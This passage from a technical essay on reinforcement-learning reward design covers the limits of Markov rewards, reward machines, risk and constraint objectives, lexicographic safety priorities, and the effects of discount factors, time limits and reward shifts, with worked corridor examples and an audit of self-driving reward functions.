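That conclusion is stronger than the example supports. The proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. If the reward can also depend on the action, a reward of 1 for action 1 in state 1, 1 for action 2 in state 2 and 0 otherwise expresses the task in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar failures exist for rewards that depend on actions, but do not prove it. When the possible environments are known and few, the designer can put the constraints for all of them into one linear program,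 which finds a shared reward if there is one.

### Values that cannot be compared

The most philosophical objection concerns completeness. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues argue that using a Markov reward function forces a goal to meet all five conditions, and that anyone who writes one down should ask whether that is appropriate. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who has written about values that may have no common measure, such as happiness and justice. A walk on the beach and a good breakfast might be a more everyday example. Chang observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass.

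Being unable to compare two things is different from liking them equally. Someone who likes two jobs equally will take whichever one offers an extra £10 a year, but someone who can't compare a career in music with one in law probably won't find that an extra £10 a year helps them choose. Yet once both careers have a number, either the numbers differ or a tiny bonus breaks the tie. Completeness excludes the second person's attitude. The mathematician Robert Aumann had criticised the condition for similar reasons by 1962, and he developed a version of the theory without it.

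A designer who can't compare some options can still specify a task with the partial orderings in the 2021 work. Alice ranks only the policies she is willing to compare, and the algorithm looks for a reward that respects those rankings. Incomparable pairs add no constraints, so they can't make the task harder to express. Another answer is that an agent has to do something, so its behaviour will favour one option whatever its designer thinks about comparability. That is true but less useful, because picking one of two options doesn't show that it was better.

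The finished reward will rank every pair of outcomes, including those Alice left open, and the agent will act on those rankings too. This matters little if she left a pair open because she had no view. But if she thought the choice belonged to someone else, such as the person the agent serves, that person no longer gets to make it. A designer can look for such cases by comparing a few pairs of outcomes under the finished reward and asking whether anyone intended those rankings.

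Decades of psychology experiments have found that people's choices often violate the other conditions as well. Bowling and colleagues answer that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so inconsistent choices needn't mean an inconsistent goal. That argument doesn't cover goals that break a condition by design, such as some goals with hard limits, risk aversion or several separate objectives.

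### Reward as one language among several

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, approach this question using the linguistic distinction between syntax, the form of an expression, and semantics, its meaning. They argue that in reinforcement learning, rewards belong to the syntax, and the meaning is a preference over policies. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and two reward functions with quite different numbers mean the same thing if they rank all policies in the same order.

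On this view, reward is one language for expressing goals, and we can ask of any such language whether it can express every goal. Abel and Ho list ten alternatives or variants, including average reward, temporal logic (which states goals with words such as "always" and "eventually") and small programs that output rewards. Many can express goals that a Markov reward can't. The languages also differ in how easily an algorithm can plan or learn with them. Markov rewards do well here because an algorithm can compute values one step at a time.

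Abel and Ho's summary overstates the earlier impossibility result. In their version, every finite environment has some task that no Markov reward expresses, but the 2021 theorem is only that some environments have such a task. The stronger claim fails in an environment with a single state, where a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest expresses any task.

They also raise the question of whether to begin with the reward or with the preference. Researchers have usually begun with the reward because it is convenient to compute with. A designer who first writes down even a dozen rankings, such as "a late delivery is better than a coin and no delivery", can check a proposed reward against them. In version A of the corridor, with a discount of 0.9, a delivery that takes 21 moves is worth about 1.2 from the start and still beats the coin, but one that takes 23 moves is worth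 about 0.98, which is less than the coin.

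## What to do when a single reward cannot express the goal

Some goals that a single reward cannot express become expressible once the designer adds a record of the past to the state. Others need two or more numbers that the learning algorithm keeps separate. It makes sense to try adding the record first, because standard algorithms still work with it.

### Goals that depend on history

Suppose that in version B of the corridor the designer wants the agent to collect two coins and then deliver the parcel. Like the earlier goal of collecting one coin first, this needs a record of past coins, which a reward machine can keep. As Subramani and colleagues define it, the machine has a finite set of machine states, a starting one, a rule for moving between them as events occur, and a reward function for each such move. Three rows describe the machine for this task:

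| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coins | Enters cell 1 from cell 2 | One coin | 0 |
| One coin | Enters cell 1 from cell 2 | Two coins | 0 |
| Two coins | Enters cell 5 | Finished | 10 |

All other moves give a reward of 0. If the agent can see the machine state as well as its cell, Q-learning works unchanged. The best route from cell 2 takes seven moves, so with a discount of 0.9 its return is $0.9^6 \times 10 \approx 5.3$, while going straight to cell 5 has a return of 0.

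Adding machine states gives the agent a larger problem to learn. Combining cells 1 to 4 with three machine states makes twelve situations instead of four, and a task that depends on ten separate yes-or-no facts about the past can need 1,024 machine states. A finite machine can't keep an unlimited count, so it can't check whether an agent has moved left exactly as often as right in an episode of any length. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying objectives and found no complete replacement for Markov rewards. Reward machines, temporal logic and average reward can each express some task that the other two can't, and the most expressive of the 17 are probably too hard to optimise in general.

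### Attitudes to risk

A standard agent prefers a 50% chance of a reward of 11, and otherwise nothing, to a certain reward of 5, because the gamble averages 5.5. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use these numbers to show that a designer may reasonably want the agent to prefer the certain 5. Economists describe such caution with a utility function that rises more slowly as the amount grows. If utility is the square root of the reward, the certain 5 has a utility of about 2.24, while the gamble has an expected utility of about 1.66.

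Skalse and Abate proved that it is generally impossible to find new Markov rewards whose total is the square root of the old total. If two Markov rewards rank all trajectories in the same order, and the discount is at least 0.5, their returns can differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor. For example, suppose each coin an agent collects gives a reward of 1, with no discounting. The first coin raises the square root of the total from 0 to 1, and the second raises it from 1 to about 1.41. The second coin should therefore give a reward of only about 0.41, so the reward has to depend on how many coins the agent already has.

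The proof covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including many that can't occur in a particular environment. Skalse and Abate mention tree-shaped environments as an exception. Only one route leads to each state in such an environment, so the state is a full record of the past and a designer can apply any function to the return.

Usually a much smaller record is enough. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add a running total of past rewards to the state and call it the stock:

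$$c_{t+1} = \frac{c_t + r_{t+1}}{\gamma}$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ puts old rewards on the same scale as new ones. With a discount of 0.9, a reward of 9 on the previous step counts as 10 now. The starting stock $c_0$ is a free choice, and Ávila Pires and colleagues used it to set which score a single trained agent aimed for in the video game Pong. However, the algorithm has to learn how to act at every level of the stock. For some goals it must also estimate the whole distribution of returns, not just the average as ordinary methods do.

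Penalising variance is another way to express caution, and it is less well behaved. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives a random reward of 0 or 1 and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. The goal is a high average total minus a penalty weight times the variance of the total. If the first reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the weight is 4, the possible rules score as follows:

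| Second reward | Total | Average | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Always 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Same as the first | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Opposite of the first | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For a general weight $\lambda$, "always 1" scores $1.5 - 0.25\lambda$ and "opposite of the first" scores 1, so the second is better when $\lambda$ is above 2. An agent must remember the first reward to follow "opposite of the first".

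Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to temporal γ-indifference and recommend adding the first reward to the state. The designer can then correct the agent's choice by giving a reward of 1 for choosing the opposite. But the variance penalty also violates independence, so no reward can reproduce the whole ranking, even with memory. With a penalty weight of 4, a certain total of 2 scores 2 and a certain total of 1 scores 1. If a coin toss replaces each total with 0 half the time, the first scores −3 and the second scores −0.5, so the order reverses. A designer who wants caution will have less trouble with a utility function such as the square root.

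### Limits on an average

Many goals set a limit on one quantity while maximising another. Suppose a delivery firm wants the highest average profit, $r_1$, as long as its noise allowance, $r_2$, doesn't run out on average. Formally, it maximises the expected total of $r_1$ while keeping the expected total of $r_2$ at or above 0. Three kinds of day are possible:

- a careful day, with profit and noise allowance of (1, 0);
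- a noisy day, (10, −1);
- a quiet day, (0, 1).

The firm prefers the careful day to the noisy one because the noisy one breaks the limit. If each is mixed half and half with the quiet day, the careful mixture averages (0.5, 0.5) and the noisy mixture averages (5, 0). Both mixtures respect the limit, so the firm now prefers the noisy one for its higher profit. This violates independence, which forbids a preference from reversing when both options are mixed with the same third option in the same proportion. The preference reverses because the quiet day leaves some allowance unused, and only the noisy day turns it into profit.

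People usually try to express such a goal in one reward by adding the quantities with a weight, as in $r_1 + w r_2$. In a 2020 blog post, the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári showed that this generally doesn't solve a constrained problem, and Bowling and colleagues count his result among the main challenges to the reward hypothesis. The firm's three days illustrate the problem. Its best policy is to choose noisy and quiet days with equal probability. With the combined reward, a noisy day is worth $10 - w$ and a quiet day $w$, so the agent always chooses noisy days and breaks the limit if $w$ is below 5, and never chooses them if $w$ is above 5. At exactly 5, the equal mix is optimal, but so is making noise every day. An ordinary reward always has at least one optimal policy that doesn't randomise, so it can never make a randomised policy the only optimal one.

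The standard remedy is to keep the two signals separate and adjust the weight $w$ during training. The algorithm raises $w$ while the average of $r_2$ is below 0 and lowers it while the average is above 0. For the firm, $w$ would hover around 5 while the agent switched between all noisy days and all quiet ones. The agent's average behavior over many stages of training may be right even when the final policy is one of the extremes, so the designer may have to save several policies and choose among them at random.

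A limit on the average also permits many individual violations. The firm's best policy exceeds the allowance on half its days. If the neighbours care about every day, the designer has specified the wrong goal, and should include the remaining allowance in the state and rule out actions that would exceed it.

### Several objectives at once

A relief lorry can take ten crates of food to one village, ten to another, or four to each by a slower road. No weighted sum of the two deliveries ranks the balanced trip highest. If the first village has weight $w$ and the second $1-w$, the trips score $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4, and one of the first two scores is always at least 5.

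This often does no harm. A driver who tosses a coin each morning to decide which village gets the ten crates delivers an average of (5, 5), which is better for both villages than a balanced trip that delivers (4, 4). If the villages can store food, nobody should want the balanced trip. But if the food spoils by evening, one village goes hungry every day, so it matters that each episode is balanced.

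In that case a single reward still works, provided the state records how many crates each village has received. The designer rewards the agent whenever the smaller of the two totals rises, so the one-village trips earn 0 and the balanced trip earns 4. The drawback is that the reward becomes sparser, because a delivery to the village that is already ahead earns nothing.

Goals about the averages themselves are harder to express. Skalse and Abate assume that the designer has several Markov rewards and ranks policies by some rule that uses only their expected returns. They proved that one Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if a weighted sum of the original rewards does so. This rules out, apart from trivial cases:

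- ranking policies by their worst objective;
- counting how many objectives reach a target;
- maximising one objective once another has reached a target;
- putting objectives in strict order of priority.

The theorem is related to one the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955, which says that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Skalse and Abate's theorem requires the reward to rank all policies correctly, not just the best ones, which is stricter than some designers need. They leave open how much a designer loses by using an approximate weighted sum, which is probably the more useful question in practice.

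Skalse and Abate also sketch a remedy for rules that combine the averages smoothly. Their algorithm estimates a separate average for each objective, instead of a single one, and adjusts the policy to raise the combined score. This amounts to using a weighted sum whose weights change during training. Under a softened version of "raise the worst objective", for example, the village that is behind gets more weight. They leave the algorithm's development to later work.

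If nobody can write the objectives down as formulas, an algorithm can try to learn them from people's judgements. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026), a person compares two trajectories and says that one is better, that they are equally good, or that they are incomparable. The algorithm infers a separate score for each objective from these answers. Researchers commonly discard pairs that people can't decide between, although such pairs show where the objectives conflict.

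Keeping the "incomparable" answers makes learning harder. This answer should be likely when one car journey is much faster but much less safe than another, and equally likely when the journeys swap places. Halfway between these two cases, the journeys are the same, so the answer should be unlikely. The error that the algorithm minimises for this answer is therefore higher in the middle than at either end, which means it isn't convex, and convex functions are the easiest to minimise. Drago and colleagues proved that no reasonable model of these answers avoids the problem. Their method also requires knowing in advance how many objectives there are.

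### Strict priorities

A designer may want safety to come before everything else, with no amount of reward making up for any extra risk. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give a precise condition for this, which they call Safety First. There is a disastrous outcome $o^\dagger$ such that, for any safe lotteries $p$ and $q$ and any probability $\varepsilon$ above zero,

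$$\varepsilon\, o^\dagger + (1-\varepsilon)\,p \;\prec\; q$$

where $\prec$ means "is worse than". However good $p$ is and however poor $q$ is, the slightest chance of disaster makes $p$ the worse choice. This is the attitude of the traveller who won't accept any risk of a crash, and it breaks continuity.

A large penalty for disaster only approximates the goal of never risking disaster for more reward. Suppose a robot can either earn 1 safely or try to earn 10 with a one in a thousand chance of crashing, in which case it gets only the penalty. A penalty above 8,990 makes it choose the safe option. But if the chance of a crash is one in a million, the penalty must be about nine million, and any fixed penalty fails once the risk is small enough.

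Shakerinava and colleagues show that the goal needs a pair of numbers, which the agent compares lexicographically, the way a dictionary orders words. A safe outcome has the pair $(0, u')$, where $u'$ is its ordinary utility, and a disaster has $(-1, 0)$. On average, the safety number is minus the probability of disaster. The agent compares safety numbers and looks at utility only when they tie. If the preference is also memoryless, an ordinary step $t$ followed by a future $h$ has the pair

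$$u(t \cdot h) = \big(u_1(h),\;\; (1+u_1(h))\,r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u_2(h)\big)$$

The factor $1+u_1(h)$ is the probability that the future stays safe, so a reward counts for less if a disaster may follow it. For example, if a step gives a reward of 4 and the agent then has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster and receives no further reward, the pair is (−0.1, 3.6).

Priorities of this kind are easier to work with than limits on an average. A constrained problem may need a policy that randomises, and the best fixed policy may depend on where the agent starts. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that with lexicographic rewards, as with ordinary ones, some non-random policy is best from every starting state. But their theorem assumes that all discounts are below 1, and the formula above doesn't discount the safety number, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the case that motivated it.

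The practical drawback is that utility matters only when options are exactly equally safe. If every route has a slightly different chance of an accident, the robot will give up any amount of reward to reduce its risk from 0.0101 to 0.0100. Even that difference may be noise, since the robot has to estimate the probabilities from experience. If staying in the dock is safest, it will never leave. Some algorithms therefore allow a little slack in the higher priority, which means accepting some risk. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that objectives that can't be traded off may be uncommon, and that a simpler scalar reward may be enough in a known, fixed environment.

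When scores have an upper limit, giving the less important score a small weight can also approximate a strict priority. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes language-model agents that search for documents before answering a question. Their reward is the answer score plus a quarter of the retrieval score. Both scores range from 0 to 1, so a fully correct answer always beats a completely wrong one. But retrieval can outweigh a smaller difference in answer scores. An answer that scores 0.6 with perfect retrieval gets 0.85, which beats an answer that scores 0.8 with a retrieval score of 0.

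### Goals about what the agent could do

The goal "always be able to return to the start" requires an agent to keep the option of going back, even if it never uses it. Skalse and Abate call such goals modal. They proved that an ordinary reward can express any modal goal in one known environment, but that no single reward can express the same goal in every environment, except in trivial cases. For example, someone with a plan of a house can list the rooms that a cleaning robot can't leave and penalise it for entering them, but that list would be wrong in a different house.

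The remedy is to let the reward depend on a model of how the environment works, and to recompute it when the environment changes. This takes a lot of computation and requires an accurate model, which reinforcement learning methods are often designed to work without. It may still be worth doing for a robot that trains in simulation, because the goal of staying out of states from which an accident is possible leaves more room for errors in the simulator than the goal of not having an accident.

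### The dispute over scalar reward

Silver and colleagues claim that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. They regard methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that the single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with one entry. They add that weighted sums miss some good compromises, as in the lorry example, and can't express strict priorities.

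A scalar reward can represent any weighted sum of objectives. Skalse and Abate show that weighted sums are also the only rules for ranking policies by their average results that a Markov reward can represent.

Whether a scalar reward can express risk aversion depends partly on whether the reward can use the past. Skalse and Abate's theorem concerns Markov rewards, which depend only on the current transition, but the environment that Silver and colleagues describe can respond to the whole history. A scalar reward that uses the history can express risk aversion that comes from a utility function. It still can't express a variance penalty, because that violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory.

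A similar problem arises when an agent has objectives with different discount factors. Bowling and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Silviu Pitis and colleagues whose title is its conclusion, *Rational multi-objective agents must admit non-Markov reward representations*. For example, an agent might choose between 1 unit of an objective with a discount factor of 0.9 and 2 units of one with a discount factor of 0.5. If the choice comes immediately, the second option is worth more, by 2 to 1. If it comes two steps later, the first is worth more, by 0.81 to 0.5, as valued from the start. The right action in the same state therefore depends on how much time has passed, which a Markov reward can't reflect.

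A clock solves the problem. If $a$ and $b$ are the patient and impatient rewards and $k$ is the number of steps so far, the single reward

$$a + \left(\tfrac{5}{9}\right)^k b$$

with a discount of 0.9 gives the same total as the two objectives with their separate discounts. This also answers one of Vamplew and colleagues' arguments from biology. They say that an animal's pain and hunger couldn't be combined in one reward signal because pain needs an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours. A difference in time scale only shows that the signal needs some memory. Similarly, food can be worth more to a hungry animal under a single reward if hunger is part of the state.

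Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger case on flexibility. In version A of the corridor, an agent that learns about parcels and coins separately learns that moving right yields a discounted 0.81 of a parcel and moving left yields one coin. If the value of a coin rises from 1 to 9, the agent can switch to coins immediately, because 9 is more than the parcel's discounted value of 8.1. An agent that has learned only the combined values has to relearn them. This is an advantage in learning, but it doesn't show that the combined reward failed to express the goal.

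Vamplew, Smith and colleagues strengthened their claim about safety between versions. They call scalar reward undesirable for building artificial general intelligence in the preprint, but insufficient for building a version aligned with human interests in the journal article (2022), because of unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour. The Safety First condition supports part of this, since a designer who won't accept any extra risk in return for reward needs more than one number. But a separate safety score, even with top priority, protects only against the hazards it measures.

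### Separate rubric scores for language models

Developers who train language models face this choice when they grade answers with a rubric, a list of criteria such as "mentions the correct dose". A second model marks each criterion as met or not, and the usual reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) instead sorted the criteria into five classes (accuracy, completeness, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality) and trained on one class at a time, switching between classes during training.

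They used 4,000 examples from HealthBench, a set of health questions with rubrics by experts, for training and another 1,000 for evaluation. They trained four sizes of the Qwen3 language model, each with five random seeds, and gave both methods the same number of updates:

| Model | Weighted sum | One class at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.750 | 0.761 |
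| Qwen3-14B | 0.762 | 0.788 |

The gains are consistent but small, between 0.011 and 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lan and colleagues report standard errors of about 0.08 to 0.18 points, but 1.67 for the largest model. If a point is a hundredth of the scale, the smaller errors make the gains convincing, but an error of 1.67 points would leave the largest model's gain of 2.6 points in doubt.

Their explanation is that averaging hides differences between answers. With equal weights, an accurate but incomplete answer and a complete but inaccurate one both score 0.5, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. In a separate measurement with 16 answers to each question, the variance of the weighted sum was 0.10, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for the individual classes. But their update divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers, so shrinking all the rewards in a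 group by the same factor has no effect. Lower variance therefore can't be the whole explanation, although ties and a poorer ordering of the answers might still matter.

The experiment still uses weighted sums, because each class score is a weighted average of its criteria. Training on the classes in turn also changes how much influence each one has, and Lan and colleagues' main comparison doesn't separate that effect from the benefit of keeping the scores apart. The order of the classes matters too. For the 4B model, five random orders averaged 0.712, while a search that tried each class on 30% of the data before choosing the next one reached 0.746, though training took about 30% longer.

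## Choosing reward sizes, episode ends and the discount factor

Once a goal is in a form that a reward can express, the designer still has to choose the reward sizes, the rule for ending an episode and the discount factor. Only some changes to these settings alter which policy is best, and the designer can often work out which ones on paper before training anything.

### Multiplying every reward by a constant

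Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number leaves the policies in the same order, because it multiplies every return by that number. In version A of the corridor, with a discount of 0.9, the delivery is worth 8.1 and the coin 1. If every reward is ten times as large, they are worth 81 and 10. The change has to cover every reward, because doubling only the delivery reward changes how many coins a delivery is worth.

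Reward scale can still affect how well the agent learns. In the earlier policy-gradient example, one episode raised the probability of moving right from cell 2 from 0.50 to about 0.59. With rewards ten times as large and the same step size, one episode would raise it to about 0.97. This is harmless here because right is the better move, but when returns depend on chance, one lucky episode could make the agent nearly stop trying other actions. Dividing the step size by ten undoes the effect. Developers of language models often penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting point, and larger rewards reduce the penalty's relative effect unless the developers increase it in proportion.

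### Adding a constant to every step

Adding a constant to the reward for every step is safe only if it adds the same total to every policy's return. This happens when all episodes have the same length. It also happens when the task never ends, because a constant $c$ then adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the value of every state.

In version A, a delivery takes three moves and the coin takes one. Without discounting, a cost of $c$ per step makes them worth $10 - 3c$ and $1 - c$:

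| Cost per step | Delivery | Coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 4.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| 5 | −5 | −4 |

Designers often add a small penalty per step to discourage delay. Here, a penalty of 1 does that without changing the best policy. With a penalty above 4.5, the agent does best by taking the coin, because that ends the episode sooner.

A bonus per step has the opposite effect. With a discount of 0.9 and a bonus of $k$, an agent that paces between cells 2 and 3 forever earns $10k$, while one that delivers the parcel earns $8.1 + 2.71k$. If $k$ is above about 1.11, the best policy never delivers the parcel. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives a similar example, in which changing the reward per step to +1 makes every optimal policy avoid the goal.

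Learning the reward from people's comparisons can also introduce the constant. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* points out that if people compare single steps, all reward functions that differ by a constant fit their answers equally well. The learned constant is therefore arbitrary, yet it may determine whether the agent should finish the task.

Farama Foundation's *Rewards*, a documentation page for a driving simulator, contradicts itself about shifting rewards. It justifies keeping rewards between 0 and 1 by stating that shifting them doesn't affect the optimal policy, but it also forbids negative rewards because they may encourage an agent to crash early and end the episode. The warning is right, so shifting rewards can change the optimal policy when an agent can end the episode early.

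A designer who needs to add a constant to every reward in an episodic task can offset the effect by adjusting the final reward. With a discount of 0.9 and a bonus of 1 per step, an agent that finishes misses the bonus on every later step, a loss worth 9 at the time of its last move. Adding another 9 to the final reward makes the coin worth 11 from the start and the delivery 18.1. Both values rise by 10, so the delivery is still worth 7.1 more than the coin.

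### Real endings and time limits

Learning algorithms count the value of everything after an episode ends as zero. This is correct when the parcel has arrived, but not when the episode stops only because time has run out. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard programming interface for reinforcement learning environments, calls an ending that depends on the state "termination" and one that depends on time "truncation".

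Confusing a time limit with a real ending damages the agent's estimates. Suppose that in version A the estimates are correct, at 9 for cell 3 and 10 for cell 4, and a time limit stops the episode just as the agent moves from cell 3 to cell 4. The temporal-difference target should be $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$, which leaves the estimate for cell 3 unchanged. A program that treats the time limit as a real ending uses a target of 0, and with a step size of 0.5 the estimate falls to 4.5.

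*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tested this on a small grid with two goals. A Q-learning agent whose program treated time limits as real endings failed to learn the policy that would be best without a limit. The remedy is to keep using the estimated value of the last state the agent reached before the time limit. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from the same change in simulated walking robots, and says that researchers often don't document their rules for ending episodes. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the correction standard practice, and *rl-triton* (2026) builds it into low-level training code.

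Sometimes the deadline is part of the task. A driver in a ten-lap race should plan for exactly ten laps, but if the experimenter merely stops recording after ten laps, the driver should plan to keep racing. When the deadline is part of the task, the program should treat it as a termination and include the time left in the state, because the best move on the last lap may be a poor one on the first.

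### How the discount factor changes the best policy

In version A of the corridor, the delivery is worth $10\gamma^2$ from the start and the coin is worth 1, so the delivery is better when the discount factor $\gamma$ is above $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.316$.

In version B the coin comes back, and an agent can collect one on its first move and another every two moves after that. Collecting coins for ever is worth

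$$1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}$$

The two options are equally good when $10\gamma^2 = 1/(1-\gamma^2)$, or

$$10\gamma^2(1-\gamma^2) = 1$$

Substituting $x = \gamma^2$ gives $x^2 - x + 0.1 = 0$, with solutions $x \approx 0.113$ and $x \approx 0.887$. The delivery is best only when $\gamma$ is between their square roots, about 0.336 and 0.942.

| Discount factor | Delivery | Coins for ever |
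|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 8.10 | 5.26 |
| 0.95 | 9.03 | 10.26 |
| 0.99 | 9.80 | 50.25 |

(Collecting a few coins before the delivery is never better than both of these. If one detour for a coin is worth making, the agent is back in cell 2 afterwards and the next detour is worth making too.)

A discount factor of 0.99 is common, but here it makes the parcel worth very little by comparison. The range of suitable discount factors shrinks as the corridor gets longer. If a delivery took eight moves instead of three, no discount factor would make delivering the parcel the best policy in version B.

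*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that in deterministic environments, the best policy can change with the discount factor if and only if the agent can face a choice between a smaller immediate reward and a larger delayed one. In version B, the coin is the small early reward when the discount factor is low. When the discount factor is high, the single delivery is small compared with the endless coins the agent could collect later.

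At high discount factors, the agent prefers collecting coins because a delivery ends all further reward. If a new parcel arrives immediately after each delivery, and the program counts rewards across these restarts, repeated delivery is worth $10\gamma^2/(1-\gamma^3)$. With a discount factor of 0.99, that is about 330, compared with about 50 for the coins, and delivery is best at every discount factor above about 0.33. A designer who sees an agent collecting coins might therefore do better to reconsider what happens after a delivery than to search for a discount factor that hides the problem.

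### Average reward and tasks without an end

For tasks that never end, the designer can use the average reward per step instead of the discounted sum. In version B, delivering parcels continually averages about 3.33 per step and collecting coins averages 0.5, whatever the discount factor. But an average over an endless future ignores any finite delay, so an agent that wastes its first million steps and then delivers parcels steadily has the same average as one that starts at once.

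Average and discounted reward agree when the discount factor is close enough to 1. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that every finite environment has a threshold, the Blackwell discount factor, above which the policies that are best with discounting stay the same and are also best on average. In the original version B, where nothing follows a delivery, the threshold is about 0.953. It is higher than the 0.942 from cell 2 because an agent in cell 4 is one move from the parcel and three from the coin, so it has to give later rewards more weight before it turns back. The threshold is hard to calculate in larger environments, and researchers are still working on estimates, including in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026).

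But discount factors near 1 make learning harder. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, explain this by splitting the value of a state into three parts:

$$v_\pi(s) = \frac{\bar{r}}{1-\gamma} + d(s) + \varepsilon(s)$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the policy's true average reward, $d(s)$ measures how much better or worse than average the state is, and $\varepsilon(s)$ is an error that vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The first part is the same for every state, so it doesn't help the agent choose between actions, but it grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

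Their smallest example is a cycle of three states, A, B and C, with a reward of 3 for moving from A to B and 0 for the other moves. With a discount factor of 0.99, the states' values are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99, so a 2% error in one estimate is about as large as the biggest difference between states. Subtracting the average reward of 1 from every reward changes the values to 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. This removes the 100 that all three values share and keeps the differences between them.

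In practice the algorithm has to estimate the average reward, $\bar{R}$, as it learns. A running average of the rewards works if the agent follows the policy it is evaluating. Otherwise the average describes the wrong policy, so Naik and colleagues adjust $\bar{R}$ using the temporal-difference error instead:

$$\delta = R_{t+1} - \bar{R} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t), \qquad \bar{R} \leftarrow \bar{R} + \eta\,\alpha\,\delta$$

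The step sizes are $\alpha$ for the values and $\eta\alpha$ for the average. (When the agent's behaviour differs from the policy it is evaluating, the algorithm also weights each update to correct for the difference.)

Naik and colleagues tested Q-learning with and without centering on a queue where the agent accepts or rejects jobs worth 1, 2, 4 or 8. Centering did at least as well as ordinary Q-learning at every discount factor, and its performance didn't drop as the discount factor approached 1. With a discount factor of 0.999, the typical size of the learned values was 1,434 without centering and 0.51 with it. Naik and colleagues also tested five variants of the problem, adding −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward, which doesn't change the best long-run policy in a continuing task. Ordinary Q-learning behaved very differently across the variants, while the centered version learned at about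 the same rate.

Other researchers have since tried the method on harder tasks. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) reports average improvements in reward rate of 9% to 158% on simulated robots, depending on the algorithm. The larger percentages may partly reflect a low baseline, but the earlier experiments also found improvements.

Centering is unsuitable for tasks with real endings. Naik and colleagues describe a grid where every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. The average reward is −1, so subtracting it turns every reward into 0, and the agent gets the same return whether it reaches the goal or wanders forever.

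They also treat the discount factor as a setting of the algorithm, whereas in Bowling and colleagues' theorem it is part of the goal. Treating it as a setting is reasonable if the designer cares only about long-run average reward, because the designer can then choose any discount factor that helps the agent increase that average.

### An audit of rewards for self-driving cars

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, ten of them closely. They developed eight checks that a designer can apply to any reward function:

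1. Does it reward ways of behaving as well as outcomes? Thirteen of the 19 clearly did.
2. Does it rank trajectories as people would? Seven of the nine that Knox and colleagues could test failed.
3. Does it accept more risk than people would? All nine did.
4. Does the trained agent exploit a loophole?
5. Does it leave out an outcome that matters?
6. Does it count the same outcome twice?
7. Did the designer adjust it until the agent performed well? All eight teams that described their process did.
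8. Does the description include the reward function, discount factor, ending conditions and length of a time step? Only one of the ten papers gave them all in full.

Failing any of checks 1 to 4 shows a flaw, while failing any of the others is a warning.

For check 2, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven reward functions gave the car that crashed a higher return. Rewards for progress along the road can easily add up to more than a fixed collision penalty.

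Check 3 looks for the break-even chance of success, $p$, at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Suppose the returns are 0 for staying parked, 10 for a successful trip and −90 for a crash. Then $p$ is 0.9, so driving has the same expected return as staying parked when there is one crash for every nine successful trips. If each trip is 10 km and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 95 km. For the break-even rate to be one crash per 100,000 successful trips, the return for a crash would have to be −1,000,000.

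None of the nine reward functions required driving more safely than a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even under the strictest, a car would count as acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues roughly estimate such a driver does. One of the nine came from a racing video game, so real-world standards don't apply to it.

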